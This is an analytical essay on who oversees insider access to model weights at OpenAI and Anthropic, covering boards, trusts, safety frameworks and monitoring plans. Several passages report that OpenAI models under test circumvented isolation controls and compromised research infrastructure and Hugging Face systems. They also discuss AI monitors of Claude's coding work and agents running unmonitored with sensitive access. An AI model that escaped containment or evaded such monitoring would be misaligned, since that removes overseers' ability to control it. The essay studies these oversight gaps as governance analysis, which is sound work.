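The *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) is OpenAI's main policy on capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It assigns the first judgment to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. For each model the framework covers, the group reads a report on capabilities and, where needed, another on safeguards. It then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or adding protections.

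The chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. He or his delegate also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. Under the framework, management can decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision.

After that, the SSC is "given visibility into processes" and can review decisions, and the board may reverse a decision or impose a different one. For access, this means a right to be told and a power to overrule, but no approval beforehand. The memorandum, six months later, goes further and promises the committee a right to approve. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that appears to draw on one by TechCrunch, the committee has the final say on releases. The accounts are compatible if the chief executive decides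 first and the committee can then stop him.

This process covers access as part of a model's security. Once a model reaches the framework's "High" level of capability, OpenAI must have suitable security controls in place while developing it, and the safeguards report must match each risk to the controls that address it. The Safety Advisory Group could learn from such a report who can access the weights, but it would be less likely to learn of later changes. The framework's examples of events that call for a review include launching a frontier model, deploying a much more capable agent inside the company and releasing weights, but not a change in which employees can read them.

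Management also controls the framework itself. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed amendments, and its recommendation goes to the chief executive through the usual process. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that the framework still described OpenAI's structure from before the restructuring and omitted the committee's power to require mitigation.

By then OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that models under test had circumvented the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. The company was also tightening network access and permissions across its research systems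 and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI publicly announced this large change to internal access. It is unclear whether the committee ordered the change, approved it or heard about it afterwards. Executives also have less reason to avoid directors when restricting access after an embarrassing failure than when widening it to speed up research.

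On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the 2025 framework's "Critical" level, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Not For Private Gain objected that the company had designated Astra "Critical" without first updating the framework, and was improvising protections it should have settled in advance. OpenAI did list specific measures for Astra, including stronger protection of its weights, but the objection concerns who got to examine the standard before the company needed it.

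Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If those documents covered access permissions and went to the committee, directors would be told regularly who and what can access a model during training.

### Who chooses AccessManager's approvers

When OpenAI described AccessManager, its service for handling access requests, in 2024, it did not say who writes the policy that designates the approvers. Whoever writes that policy decides how much protection a second approval gives. The writers could be security staff, research managers or the engineers who maintain the service, and an executive could presumably overrule any of them.

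The account predates the restructuring and the tightening of permissions in August 2026, and OpenAI may have changed or replaced the service since then. Neither the California memorandum nor Not For Private Gain's two assessments mention AccessManager.

Suppose the service still works as OpenAI described it, and a senior executive tells an administrator to add several dozen managers to the approvers for an unreleased model. Going by the framework's examples, this change would not prompt a review by the Safety Advisory Group. Kolter would learn of it if someone reported it to the company's board or if he happened to ask. The committee could then demand an explanation and probably require the company to undo the change as a mitigation measure.

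No public document gives the committee an administrator of its own, so its order would go to executives, who would pass it to the same company administrator or a colleague. If they refused, the foundation could invoke its contract with the company or replace the company's directors, and the new directors could dismiss the executives. California could sue over a breach of the memorandum. All of these remedies are slower than copying a file. The directors of 2023 had broader legal powers because the nonprofit was then responsible for managing the whole business, as Not For Private Gain points out.

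### Two boards with mostly the same members

The overlap between the two boards weakens the foundation's power to replace the company's directors. In early September 2026, nine of the foundation's ten directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Kolter was the only one who did not. To remove the company's directors, most of the foundation's board would have to vote against themselves or their colleagues.

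One practical advantage of the overlap is that a director who learns something at a company meeting does not have to persuade anyone to pass it on to the foundation. But the same person owes different duties in each role, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, doubted that directors could easily keep those duties separate. With so many foundation directors also on the commercial board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", she told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

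The foundation also has its own financial interest. It will receive additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that this could bias the committee towards speed. OpenAI agreed that directors who sit on both boards would receive yearly training in their separate duties from outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer.

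Under the agreements, the OpenAI Foundation had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who would serve only on its board. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

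In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that he was joining to help the committee oversee risk management, and that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. His technical background should let him ask better questions about permissions than most directors could. But he is only one part-time member of the committee, and as far as the announcement shows, his appointment came with no staff.

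### Recorded uses of the committee's powers

The best evidence that the committee uses its authority is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He told the court that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions its requests for information before a final review had delayed a release. He also said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, rated OpenAI compliant on this commitment and called the testimony encouraging.

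Kolter was describing his own committee's work, but he was under oath and his account is specific enough to take seriously. His reference to a final review suggests that releases wait for the committee in practice, which is more than the Preparedness Framework requires. The passage the group quotes does not identify the models, explain the delays or show what would happen if management refused, because management agreed each time. Every example concerned a release, and no published account describes the committee approving, blocking or reversing a change to staff access.

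The committee's part in the Hugging Face incident is less clear. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models, some of which OpenAI staff had noticed weeks before. The group concluded that the foundation might not be exercising the independent oversight the agreements were meant to secure, but acknowledged that much of the relevant information was private. The group's evidence that the company's controls failed is stronger than its evidence that the committee neglected its duties, because the committee may not have known about the earlier failures.

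Not For Private Gain also criticized OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet California and EU rules, as a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The newer framework applies largely to models released outside the company, while the older one also covers internal use. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer framework. The state may therefore find it harder to enforce OpenAI's commitments on internal use, where most questions about staff access arise. OpenAI (2026) maintains that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including for internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. It says that the newer framework describes how the company meets specific legal duties and that the two should be read together.

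Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the September 2024 resolution and the contract language that defines the committee's approval right, and to disclose how it told the committee about security incidents. Publishing the resolution and contract language would easily settle part of this disagreement by showing whether the committee's remit covers access policy. Neither would help a thief, unlike a list of the people who can access the weights.

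## Anthropic: what the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the board may decide

Anthropic separates its overseers more than OpenAI, where nearly the same people sit on the foundation's board and the company's. The five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the seven founders control the election of the other three. The founders gained this control with the November 2026 public share sale, in which investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The shares entitle those investors to any future dividends but give them very little say in who runs the company.

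Decisions about who can read Claude's weights are several steps removed from the election of directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how the trust and the founders choose directors, the directors supervise management, and executives and staff decide how to build, train and release the model.

### Two special shares

Anthropic has five classes of stock, only one of which was for sale, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Most of the control lies in two shares that nobody can buy on the market. Under Anthropic's draft prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's single Class T share lets it elect and remove a majority of the board but carries no vote on general stockholder business. The founders' single Class F share has 50.1% of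 the votes on general business, which includes electing the remaining directors. That percentage stays the same however many ordinary shares the company issues.

Other shareholders have less voting power. Buyers in the offering received Class A shares with one vote each. Amazon and Google hold nonvoting stock, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), and employees get an additional class of shares that votes on a few narrow matters.

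The founders hold their share through a jointly owned company. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the company generally splits its votes in the same proportions as Class A holders, Popular AI reports. Once fewer than three founders remain in the company, the founders' extra voting power passes to ordinary shareholders. The board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, making it harder for shareholders to replace directors quickly.

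The trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She also chairs the board, and her brother Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director. It is unclear whether the committee has any part in choosing the trust's four directors.

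The trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but its directors were not a majority in early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the directors as of October 7. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and, as far as loops could infer, Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so from May until at least early October the Amodeis and Razavi could have prevailed over the trust's directors in most votes by voting together.

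### How trustees are chosen, and who can remove the trust

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. No published rule gives the founders or investors a vote on who joins. Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, according to a report quoted by a commenter on a 2024 essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

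Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Anthropic announced in July 2026 that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined. The astrophysicist Chris Stubbs followed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. These three careers lend his view some support, but a former central bank chair may be better than an engineer at noticing when executives are avoiding a question.

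The trust also receives advance notice of certain actions. Under the charter in force in October, loops writes, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The notice is presumably meant to let the trust act through its directors before the transfer happens. The clause probably does not cover giving an employee permission to read the weights, since that is not a transfer in any ordinary sense, but it might cover placing a copy with a business partner. Anthropic drew up a new charter for the offering, and the press accounts of it do not mention whether this clause survived.

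Sharma (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the new charter attaches extra approval requirements to one of the trust's seats, but he does not say whose approval the trust needs. If it needs the founders' or the shareholders' approval, the trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own.

Anthropic kept the trust agreement private until it filed for the offering. According to Sharma, the voting trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can sue to enforce it. Outside shareholders can sue only if they hold at least 10% of the voting power, excluding the founders' share and any shares that trustees own. They must have held that stake continuously for a year and must keep it until the case ends. Press estimates value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, part of it in nonvoting stock, so such a stake would cost around $100 billion. No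 one who first invested in the offering could meet the one-year requirement before November 2027. In practice, if the trustees neglected their duties, only the company and its founders would likely be able to sue them.

An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust under terms that Anthropic had not published. The charter that loops examined gave them no such power. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several share classes, so loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement.

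Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus Anthropic filed, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. His summary does not give the majority they would need. If he is right, the essay's critics were correct that a way around the trust exists, but it is open to the people who work at Anthropic, not to outside investors. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share disappearing or passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. According to KSL, the directors would then still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

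Accounts differ on whether the trust can stop a decision directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that it can block important decisions. According to Popular AI's reading of the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy and exert influence mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. The Bilanz article appeared four days before Anthropic filed the terms, so Popular AI's account is the better guide to them. But the trust does have one direct veto under the company's safety framework.

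### Who decides on a Risk Report

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's released models and the riskier of its internal models. It describes what the models can do and what safeguards, including security, are in place, and explains why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the remaining risk.

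Anthropic's specialists draft the report, ask colleagues to look for weaknesses in it, and usually consult trusted outsiders. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that depend on it. They send the report to the board and the trust only after approving it, along with their decisions and the internal feedback.

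The staff's critical feedback may be the most useful part of that package. Anthropic's directors and trustees should receive it automatically, whereas Helen Toner had to ask for safety paperwork at OpenAI. But they receive it only after the decision has been made, when a model may already be in use.

The order changes when Anthropic relies on what the policy calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that other companies' models already create much of the danger, so Anthropic's own models add relatively little. If that argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either can stop the decision. The extra check makes sense because every lab could use the same argument to excuse itself while the total danger grew.

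Whether approval is needed depends largely on the word "major". When the risk from the whole industry is high and the argument is only part of the justification, the policy requires additional analysis but no approval from either body. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who would otherwise decide alone, makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy and so has a large say in whether they need permission. After reading the report, directors and trustees could object that the argument had mattered more than management admitted. Sharma suggests that investors ask who makes sure Anthropic obtains the required approvals before it proceeds. The policy does not name anyone specifically for that job.

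Between Risk Reports, Anthropic may start using a risky new model internally and discuss in the next report how it made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. If Anthropic concludes that the model is significantly riskier than those it has already analyzed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that conclusion.

### The trust's new powers in April 2026

Version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on April 29, 2026, added three provisions about the trust (Anthropic, 2026). Management must brief the trustees regularly, the trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, and the trust must approve the reviewers.

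Under the current text, the briefings cover plans for training models, tests of their capabilities, safeguards and risk analyses. The trust may ask for a public or private review and may limit it to particular sections. For example, it could request a private review of how a report describes the protection of model weights. The trust has more power than the board over the choice of reviewers, because Anthropic only has to consult the board.

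Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, and they may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They get the report with almost no redactions, within a week of when the board and the trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Under the policy, they judge whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. The policy does not give them a right to inspect the permission system, so a reviewer could find a passage on access too vague without learning who has access.

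An external review is compulsory only when a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The trust, the board, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can each decide alone that a report meets the second condition.

The trustees can also comment publicly through Anthropic's annual Public Benefit Report, whose contents page lists a closing commentary from the trust (Anthropic, 2026). A critical commentary would not bind anyone, but a publicly traded company would find it hard to ignore.

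### Who can change the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but only the board can approve them. It does so "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has only a right to give its view. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

The April powers are less secure than the trust's right to elect directors because they exist only in the policy, and the board could delete them after hearing the trustees' objections. The trustees could then replace the directors they had elected, but that would be a drastic response to losing a right to briefings.

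The board has repeatedly approved amendments to Anthropic's safety policy. After the complete rewrite of February 24, 2026, Anthropic amended the policy four times by July 8, and one of those updates consisted partly of minor changes in terminology. This weakens the argument that directors are too busy to approve changes to access rules, such as who may authorize access to the weights.

### Where a change in access would fit

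The table shows which of the four degrees of involvement the Trust and the board have in each of the policy's main decisions. The last row covers a change in staff access. No entry is "able to enforce", because the policy gives neither body its own means of carrying out a decision.

| Decision or event | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Told afterwards | Told afterwards |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on the risk from other developers | Must approve | Must approve |
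| Choice of external reviewers | Consulted | Must approve |
| Change to the Responsible Scaling Policy | Must approve | Consulted |
| Staff reports of possible breaches of the policy | Told every quarter, and promptly about serious confirmed breaches | No stated duty to tell it |
| More people able to approve access to weights | Perhaps told, in a later Risk Report | Perhaps told, in a later Risk Report |

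The "perhaps" in the last row comes from a rule about keeping Risk Reports accurate. Once Anthropic describes a safeguard in a report, it must either follow that description or track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. If a report stated that six named managers approve all access to an unreleased model's weights, and an administrator then added several dozen more approvers, directors and trustees should read about the change, possibly six months later. If the report stated only that access requires a second person's approval, the description would still be true after the change, and Anthropic might have nothing to report.

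An employee who noticed the new approvers could also report a possible breach of the policy. Management must investigate, and the board would learn of the report in its next quarterly update. If the report concerned the Responsible Scaling Officer's own conduct, at least one director would have to receive it. This route works only for changes that arguably break the policy, and an administrator can widen access considerably without contradicting it. The policy recommends that controls on insiders extend up to the chief executive, but this recommendation is for the industry as a whole, and Anthropic does not commit to following it unilaterally.

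News of such a change would most naturally go to the board's safety and risk committee. KSL identified its members in October as Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither is a company executive, which gives the committee some independence from the people whose access it might have to question. According to Sharma's account of the prospectus, the committee helps oversee the safety and security of models. "Security" could include who can read the weights, but none of the published descriptions gives the committee a specific role in access policy, access rules or administrator rights.

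The Responsible Scaling Policy assigns its governance duties to the full board and does not mention the committee in those provisions. As publicly described, the committee has less power than its counterpart at OpenAI, which can require safeguards and halt a release. Anthropic's committee may have more authority under its charter or a board resolution. It may also hear about access regularly, since nothing prevents a security chief from briefing two directors.

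### Is electing directors enough?

Anthropic's case for the trust starts with a weakness in the law, which gives the public no way to hold the directors of a public benefit corporation accountable for how they weigh the public's interests against profit. The trust is supposed to supply that accountability. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust, presents it as an attempt to adjust the ordinary mechanisms of corporate governance. On this view, electing directors is the strongest power a trust could have. Whoever chooses most of the board can, through it, replace the chief executive and everyone below him, including the people who administer access to the weights. A narrower right, such as a veto over the list of approvers, would do little against an executive who ignored it unless somebody could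 dismiss that executive.

The trust is also better placed to use this power than OpenAI's foundation, whose board overlaps with the company's. Trustees Shah, Bernanke and Stubbs were not on Anthropic's board in October and own none of its stock.

The trustees still depend on management for most of what they know. Executives give the briefings and approve the Risk Reports. Even an external reviewer starts from a document that management wrote, and the quarterly updates on possible breaches go only to the board. The four directors could tell the trustees what they learn, and they have some reason to, because the trust chose them. But they too would learn of a change in access only if someone inside the company told them.

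A separate difficulty is that the founders hold the posts of chief executive, president and board chair, and the staff who could carry out or obstruct an order on access report to them. In 2023, OpenAI's employees defeated their board by threatening to leave. At Anthropic, if Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, employees who sided with the founders could overrule the trust by voting. The vote would be lawful and final, though it would presumably take longer than a weekend.

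Financial pressure will also test the arrangement, because narrowing access slows research and Anthropic now has public shareholders and large commitments to its partners. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Other experts in the article say Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure that benefit. Directors could therefore defend either wide or narrow access as good for humanity.

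The trust's defenders are right that replacing directors is its most far-reaching power. That power is a remedy for a chief executive who keeps defying the board, but only once someone has discovered the defiance. It would do little about a quiet change to an approver list. The board seat that stood empty from May to October also suggests that the trust does not always use its main power promptly. The April 2026 additions better address the lack of information, although they depend on a policy that the board can amend.

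If all of the trust's four board seats are filled and the directors in them agree, they have the votes to pass an ordinary board resolution requiring management to tell the safety and risk committee whenever it changes who can approve access to the model weights. They would not need a new law or charter to do this.

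## Anthropic: who sets and changes the rules on insider access

Anthropic has published a lot about how its staff get access to model weights but much less about who sets the rules. Most of this information dates from May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger tier of safeguards than its earlier models had. ASL-3 addresses both misuse of a released model and theft of its weights.

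### How staff get access to the weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes controls that require an employee who needs the weights to confirm their identity with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Other controls limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic added more than 100 controls for ASL-3, including these.

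A second approver offers little protection if one administrator can edit the list of approvers. Anthropic's report describes controls that partly address this problem. Some changes to the code behind its security systems need extra reviews, and designated teams own the most critical parts. If the list is stored with that code, an administrator probably could not expand it alone. The report does not say where the list is stored or who chooses the approvers.

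The company was also still trying to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls. Anthropic does not identify who can grant these exceptions, which can widen access without a change to the written policy.

The published arrangements for overseeing these controls involve executives more than directors. In October 2024, Anthropic announced non-binding plans for an Executive Risk Council, sponsored by the company's leadership, to oversee its security programs. The May 2025 report does not mention the council. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the safety framework in force at the time, required plans for security audits and for sharing the findings with management. The policy did not require sharing them with directors, though directors may have received them too.

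The October 2024 plans also called for ending persistent, high-privilege access to the weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported that a security drive begun in April 2026 had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data. Some standing access, at least to closely related systems, therefore probably still existed 18 months after the plans.

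Anthropic says its security team directed this drive, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. The account does not mention the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, although a disruption that large would normally come up at a board meeting.

### The footnote of May 2025

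Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on May 14, 2025, shortly before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. It changed a footnote about which insiders Anthropic's security had to withstand under ASL-3. Version 2.1, then six weeks old, had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled people whom a government had recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all other "sophisticated" insiders.

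The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. All other insiders are basic insiders, and the standard still covers them. The researcher in the hypothetical case would have become a sophisticated insider as soon as the system let her file a request. Anthropic was therefore promising robust protection against employees who had no authorized way to access the weights, but not against those who did.

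The change narrowed what Anthropic had to show before releasing a model under ASL-3. It had to show that it was highly protected against the attackers the standard covered, and after May 14 those no longer included its own staff with access. If Anthropic had been unable to meet the standard, the policy would have required it to find interim measures that gave the same assurance or, failing that, to delete the weights. The change did not remove any control, and the second-approver requirement applies to exactly the people the footnote excludes.

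Version 2.2 had the same amendment rule as the current policy, under which the board approves changes in consultation with the trust. The footnote is the only change from version 2.1 that the change log lists, so that rule must have applied when the footnote came up for approval. If Anthropic followed it, the directors approved the footnote and the trustees had a chance to comment.

The public version history does not record a vote or any view from the trustees. In it, Anthropic calls the change "a minor revision". If management described it to the board the same way, the directors may have spent little time on it, but outsiders do not know which documents they saw.

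The board and the trust should also have received a description of the controls. When the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that the ASL-3 safeguards were adequate, Anthropic's policy required them to share that decision with both bodies before going ahead, along with a report on the safeguards and any feedback on it. Version 3.4 of the policy no longer requires this advance notice.

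### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic explained the change in the policy's change log. It had created ASL-3 partly for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic thought the danger came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a widely usable way to bypass the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model. The other danger that called for ASL-3 security was AI that could do research by itself, where the main concern was sabotage by the AI.

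The point about the number of employees is weaker than it looks. Even if few people could steal the weights, a single thief who published them would give everyone an unguarded model.

Critics have also pointed out that outside criminals, whom the standard still covers, often take over an employee's account. A company that cannot stop a dishonest insider may therefore struggle to stop these criminals too. Anthropic has a partial answer, because a second approver makes a single stolen account less useful. A colleague might notice something odd about an impostor's request but would be less likely to question the real employee.

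It is also unclear who counts as an insider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their cloud services, and some of their staff presumably have access to machines that process its weights. If these people are insiders, the footnote leaves out many workers whom Anthropic did not hire and does not supervise. If they are not, Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage by the companies that run its machines, which critics doubt it could do. The policy required Anthropic to document how its partners' systems met the standard, but that requirement does not settle whether the partners' staff are insiders.

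Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it, which made the change look worse. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gave a different reason for the exclusion, saying that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons could be true, because protection might be both unnecessary for models of that kind and not yet achievable. But a board told only that insiders hardly affected the risk would face a different decision from one told that Anthropic could not yet stop them.

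Outsiders can make most of these objections only because Anthropic published the change and its reasons. The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on. After the rewrite, Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" to describe its current safeguards, and sophisticated insiders are still outside their scope.

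### Controls that would bind a chief executive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt a much tougher standard for insiders. The standard applies once AI could replace a developer's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or once AI is doubling the pace of progress in the field. Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems will reach this level in early 2027.

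At that point, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access would not get significant help from its models in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, backed by controls or monitoring that limit people's ability to bypass it. These limits would apply to everyone, including the chief executive and the technical staff with the most access.

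The recommendation covers the use of models as well as theft. An executive would not need to copy the weights if an internal version of the model without the customer safeguards would do what he asked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for 11 months from May 2025, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people could use Claude without these filters. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report.

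Anthropic's own plan for the same level of capability does not mention the chief executive. The company intends to research stronger security, test its models and safeguards, and keep central records that AI will search for signs of insider misconduct. The plan relies more on detecting misuse than on preventing it. Since the industry recommendation allows for monitoring, the records could satisfy part of it, but only if they covered executives and no executive could switch them off.

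The following table compares how the policy's successive texts deal with different insiders.

| Insider | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4: advice to the industry | Version 3.4: Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with no route to the weights | Covered | Covered | Covered | AI analysis of central records |
| Employee who can request access | Covered, except for highly sophisticated people compromised by a state | Not covered | Covered | AI analysis of central records |
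| Chief executive | No separate rule | Not covered if he can request access | Covered explicitly | Not mentioned |

Anthropic argues that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, because if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. This argument is stronger for some safeguards than for others. Security that could withstand a foreign government might take months of effort away from research. Requiring a second person's approval whenever the chief executive wants to use an unrestricted model would take very little effort and give competitors no meaningful lead. Dividing the whole company into compartments would be more burdensome.

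The recommendations could become commitments in two situations. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong safety argument along the lines of the recommendations, and will delay development if necessary for as long as it keeps a significant lead. If all competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection. Anthropic itself decides whether either situation exists.

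The chief executive is one of the two people who propose changes to the policy, which makes the procedure awkward for a rule aimed at him. The policy doesn't require him to propose limits on himself, though the board could presumably ask him for a draft or pass its own resolution.

### Central records and who reads the alerts

The plan for central records is a goal in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on October 19, 2026. Anthropic describes the goal as moving toward an "eyes on everything" state, with a target date of January 1, 2027. It aims to keep comprehensive records of all its critical AI development work and wants AI to analyze them for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. One purpose is to detect any person or model that steals a model or tampers with its training.

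Roadmap goals are public targets and not firm commitments. Anthropic postponed one security project from May to September 2026 and retired its alignment goal in October, so the January date may also move. It is also unclear whether a change in permissions counts as critical development work. If it does, the system might detect an administrator adding several dozen approvers to a list.

The public roadmap does not name anyone who would receive the alerts. The unredacted version goes to all full-time employees, the board and the trust, so directors and trustees may already know who would receive them. Anthropic's existing monitoring gives some idea of the likely recipients. According to the February *Risk Report*, an AI supervisor checked a sample of what Claude did while writing code for employees and flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Other models removed common false alarms and summarized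 the rest. A researcher who specializes in controlling AI systems then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. The security team ran separate systems to catch outside attackers and malicious staff.

Directors could not read thousands of alerts a week, and most would not deserve their attention. But the researchers and security staff who received an alert about the chief executive would all work for him, so they would need a way to take it to someone who did not.

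Anthropic's policy requires complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to reach at least one director, but it has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive. Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but that executive presumably still answers to the chief executive.

The board and the trust should eventually learn some of the analysis's results, because Anthropic plans to include noteworthy findings in its Risk Reports. But management decides which findings are noteworthy, and they could be months old by the time the board and the trust see them.

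### Who sets the limits on AI agents

Individual employees set many of the limits on the agents that work inside Anthropic. In early 2026, each user of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had a list of commands the agent could run without asking. The agent usually needed the user's approval for anything else, but most users approved code changes and simple commands automatically. The February *Risk Report* acknowledges that the remaining human review appeared weak, probably because almost everything people looked at was harmless.

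Barrett and fellow engineers worried about approvers who felt unable to refuse a manager. People who approve an agent's commands don't feel that pressure, but they get used to saying yes.

More senior staff decide when a new model may be used inside the company. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a rule under which the Responsible Scaling Officer could, and usually would, allow temporary internal use of a model before the company had finished auditing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The rule was part of the alignment goal that Anthropic retired in October. The board and the trust would have learned of these decisions afterwards, from the Risk Reports.

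Anthropic had tightened its internal limits by August. It isolated its most autonomous agents or put automatic checks on them, and it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Mowshowitz's review of the August Risk Report says the report's topics include an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A board that wanted reports on only a few kinds of access could reasonably include that one.

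### The incidents of summer 2026

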